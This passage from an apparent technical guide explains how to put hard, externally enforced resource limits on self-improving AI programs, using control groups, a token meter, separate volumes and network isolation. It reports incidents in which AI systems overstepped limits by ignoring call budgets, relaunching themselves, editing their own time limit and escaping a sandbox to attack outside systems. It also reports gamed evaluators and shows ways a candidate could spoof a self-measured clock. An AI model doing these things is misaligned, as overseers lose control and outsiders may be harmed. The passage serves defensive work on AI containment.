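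The `timeout` utility also enforces a deadline, but it can miss a process that detaches itself from the script that started it. A detached process stays in its control group, so killing the whole group still stops it. According to Heo, the command that kills the group also handles new processes that start while it runs.

Disk space needs a separate limit. A control group can restrict how fast its processes write to a disk, but a program held to 100 megabytes per second can still write a terabyte in under three hours. The simplest solution is to give each run its own storage volume of, say, 50 gigabytes. GPUs also need a separate limit because processor-time limits do not cover them. If the supervisor assigns one GPU to a run, a one-hour deadline limits the run to one GPU-hour.

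Finally, the run should have no network connection except to the metering service. Otherwise, the program could send work to an outside computer or call a language model with a key that the meter does not control.

### A meter for the language model

A call to a language model uses processors somewhere else, so a program can run up a large bill while its own group does almost nothing. A metering service prevents this by holding the only key to the model. The program sends its requests to the service, which forwards them until the allowance runs out:

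```
def handle(request, run):
    most = count_tokens(request.prompt) + request.replies * request.max_length
    with lock:
        if run.calls >= 500 or run.tokens + most > 1_000_000:
            return "Error: budget used up"
        run.calls += 1
        run.tokens += most
    reply = call_model(request, SECRET_KEY)
    with lock:
        run.tokens -= most - tokens_billed(reply)
    return reply
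```

A token is a piece of text, often a short word or part of one, and companies usually charge by the token. Because nobody knows in advance how long a reply will be, the meter reserves enough for the longest possible reply and returns the unused part afterwards. If a request is for 20 replies, the meter reserves enough for all 20.

The lock makes the meter check and reserve budget for one request at a time. Without it, 50 requests could arrive together when the budget covers only one more, and all 50 could pass the check before the meter had counted any. The meter also has to identify the run by the connection the request came through. If it relied on a name inside the request, a program could charge its calls to another run.

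A time limit is a poor substitute for a limit on the number of calls to the language model. In their theoretical analysis of STOP, Zelikman and colleagues point out that limiting running time also limits calls, because a program that runs for time b can make at most b/k calls if each takes time k. Their analysis assumes that the program makes one call at a time. If a call takes ten seconds, an hour allows 360 calls in sequence but 18,000 if the program makes 50 at once. STOP itself had a separate limit on the number of calls.

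A call limit restricts how many calls an agent can make, but not what it uses them for. In PostTrainBench, an agent used a key meant for grading to generate training data, and a generous call limit would have allowed that. A dedicated grading service could accept only the trained model's answers, write the grading prompt itself and return a grade, so that the agent would have no general access to the grading model.

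### The known incidents under this design

The table shows what these controls would have done in two incidents from STOP and three from the AI Scientist. Nobody has rerun the incidents with the controls in place, so the outcomes are inferred from how the controls work.

| Incident | Control that stops it | What the program would see |
|---|---|---|
| STOP programs ignored their call budget | The meter refuses further calls | An error message instead of a reply |
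| A STOP program tried to create a new model object with a larger allowance | The meter counts calls by run, whichever object makes them | The new object works until the run's shared allowance is gone, then gets the same error |
| The AI Scientist's script relaunched itself | The process limit, then the deadline for the whole group | An attempt to start another copy fails, and later every copy ends without warning |
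| The AI Scientist saved nearly a terabyte of checkpoints | The 50-gigabyte volume | A write fails because the disk is full |
| The AI Scientist extended its own time limit | The supervisor's clock | The edit appears to work, but the run still ends after an hour |

The relaunching script shows why a run needs more than one limit. The limit of 200 processes soon stops the script if each copy keeps running after it starts the next. But if each copy exits after starting the next, the number of processes never grows, and only the deadline stops the chain.

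How a limit is reported affects what the model does next. A model that treats a time-out as an error to fix, as the AI Scientist's did, might waste several attempts on edits that gain no time. The supervisor can avoid this by telling the model which limit ended the run and that no edit can change that limit. It should also record why the run ended somewhere outside the run's files, so that a person can later tell whether the program ran out of memory or crashed because of a bug.

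### How a limit stays soft by mistake

Engineers can set a limit outside the program and still leave a way around it. One mistake is to count calls separately for each object in the code:

```
model = LanguageModel(budget=10)
spare = LanguageModel(budget=1000)
```

Both objects enforce their own call budgets correctly, but a program that can create the second object can make 1,010 calls in total. Calls therefore have to be counted per billed account rather than per object.

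Budgets can also multiply when one program runs another. In STOP, an improver tests each new improver on several tasks, and the new improver makes its own language model calls. If an improver can test 20 new versions on five tasks each, and each version can make ten calls per task, the total can reach 1,000 calls without any version exceeding its limit. Capping the total therefore requires a meter for the whole run. Zelikman and colleagues express their method's compute use as a product of this kind.

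Limits on single processes can have a similar gap. The Linux manual page *getrlimit(2)* describes a set of limits that are older than control groups, most of which apply to one process at a time. A child process inherits its parent's limits, but its count of processor time starts at zero, according to *fork(2)*. If a script with a 60-second limit on processor time starts 100 children, they can use 100 minutes between them.

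| Resource | What the program sees at the limit | What the limit misses |
|---|---|---|
| Processor time | A warning signal every second, then a forced end | Each child starts again from zero |
| Memory | A request for more memory fails | Each process may use the full amount |
| Number of processes | An attempt to start another process fails | Programs with administrator rights are exempt |
| File size | The program ends, or the write fails | Any number of files can reach the maximum size |

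A ten-gigabyte limit on file size would not have prevented the terabyte of checkpoints, because 100 files of that size add up to a terabyte.

Each of these older limits has a "soft" value, which Linux enforces, and a "hard" value, which is the highest the soft one can go. An ordinary program can raise its soft value up to the hard one, so the soft value alone does not restrict it. It can lower its hard value but never raise it. Setting the soft limit on processor time below the hard one is still useful, because a program that reaches the soft limit gets a warning and can save its best result before Linux kills it at the hard limit.

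The user account also matters, because a process can change the limits of another process running under the same account. A candidate that shares the supervisor's account could lower the supervisor's limit on processor time until Linux killed the supervisor. Many containers run programs with administrator rights by default, which also removes the process-count limit in the table above.

Another mistake is to let the program measure its own use. One of STOP's evaluators gave each candidate 100 milliseconds per test and worked roughly like this:

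```
exec(candidate_code, globals())
start = time.time()
predictions = algorithm(training_data, test_data)
if time.time() - start > 0.1:
    return 0
```

The evaluator loads the candidate into its own process and checks the clock only after the candidate has finished, so it never checks a candidate that runs forever. A candidate could also include the line `time.time = lambda: 0`, which makes the clock always return zero, so every test would appear to take no time. This is a weakness in the code, not a documented exploit. A scaffold that adds up its own token use and reports the total to a supervisor has the same problem, because rewriting the scaffold can change the total it reports.

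Two other STOP evaluators ran the candidate in a separate thread and waited up to ten milliseconds for an answer. The evaluator regains control on time, but Python cannot kill a thread from outside, so a slow candidate can keep running in the background and take processor time from later candidates. A separate process avoids this because the operating system can kill it.

Even an honest count allows an overrun if the check comes only before each step. The published algorithm for AIDE² has a loop of this form:

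```
while total_cost < budget:
    total_cost += run_next_step()
```

If an agent has spent $4.99 of a $5 budget, the loop still starts another step. If that step costs 80 cents, the total is $5.79. A run can therefore exceed its budget by almost the full cost of one step. This follows from the loop as written, and Srikanth and colleagues do not report any overruns.

The starting agent put its full history into each prompt for a new or improved solution, so its prompts kept growing and its last step could also be among the most expensive. By the end of the runs on two benchmarks, its prompts were typically about 50 times as long as the final agent's. If an agent runs several steps at once, each can add to the overrun.

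The solution is the same as for tokens. Before each step, the meter reserves the most that the step could cost, including the price of running its code until the time limit. If the remaining budget does not cover that amount, the step does not start, so some money may go unspent. For example, if a step could cost up to a dollar, a run with a $5 budget may stop when it has spent just over $4.

Agents limited by steps instead of dollars can still run up different costs. On FML-Bench, a set of machine-learning research tasks, Srikanth and colleagues limited every agent to 100 steps, but the agents could send very different amounts of text to the model in each step.

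A budget that actually constrains an agent can encourage useful changes. On the benchmarks with a dollar limit, shorter prompts let an agent afford more steps. The outer agent in AIDE² also considered combining the answers from several model calls, but it repeatedly noted that the extra calls would use money that could pay for further search, and none of those proposals survived selection.

### What limits cannot do

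A resource limit does not correct a wrong score. The STOP program with an accuracy above 1,000% and Codex's false compiler could both have stayed within every limit described here. Tight limits might even favour such programs, since looking up a stored answer takes almost no time and a legitimate solution may not finish in time. That is a conjecture, but it fits Thaman's finding that agents took more shortcuts when the legitimate solution needed more steps.

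Limits can also cut off good but slow solutions. In STOP, the first improver scored 61% with GPT-4 and 65% with the weaker GPT-3.5. Zelikman and colleagues attribute this mainly to GPT-4's more complex solutions, which ran out of time more often. One kind of solution trained a neural network for a thousand passes through the data. Some of these programs might have given better answers with more time, but the limit prevented the search from testing that.

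This gets worse when the stated limit differs from the enforced one. In a STOP task about assigning facilities to locations, the description at the top of the evaluator listed a limit of 500 milliseconds, but the code stopped waiting after 10. A candidate that took 100 milliseconds would have met the stated limit but scored zero on that test.

Designers can reduce the loss by keeping the best result so far. Srikanth and colleagues did this on ALE-Bench, where each run had a main limit of $5 and additional limits of 200 steps and 12 hours. A run that reached one of the additional limits received the score of its best available candidate. This works after a sudden kill only if the program has already saved that candidate where the supervisor can read it. Linux can also freeze a group of processes instead of killing it, so that a person can inspect them and decide whether to give the run more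 time.

The same time limit can allow different amounts of work on different runs. Linux measures processor use in time, regardless of clock speed, so a candidate gets less done when the processor slows down. On a busy machine, a limit on elapsed time can also stop a program that would have finished on an idle one. If the limit is close to a typical running time, the search may reject candidates partly by chance.

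Hard limits also depend on the software that enforces them. Heo describes Linux's memory tracking as "not completely water-tight", although it covers all the major uses. The `cpu.max` setting does not apply to some processes, such as those with real-time priority. OpenAI reported that, in July 2026, agents in one of its evaluations left the environment meant to contain them and attacked an outside company's systems.

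A limit can also fail silently. According to the Linux man-pages, Linux returns no error when a program tries and fails to set a limit on processor time. Programs can still set an old limit on physical memory, but it has had no effect since Linux 2.4. An engineer who only reads the configuration could believe that both limits were working.

Engineers should therefore test the limits before a search with a program that deliberately tries to loop forever, fill the memory and disk, start thousands of processes and request too many replies from the model. Each attempt should fail in the expected way, and the supervisor should record why. The test should also run these attempts from a child process, since a limit that stops the parent may not stop its children.

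No published study appears to have run the same self-improving system under soft limits and then under hard ones while changing nothing else. Zelikman and colleagues describe what happened when they did not strictly enforce STOP's budgets, but give no matching results for strict enforcement. Thaman's hardened tasks come closest to this comparison, but they mainly changed access to files and evaluation code. The case for hard limits therefore rests on how the limits work and on incident reports. These are good evidence that a correctly configured limit will stop an overrun, but they don't show whether a search under hard limits finds better programs or exploits its evaluator less.
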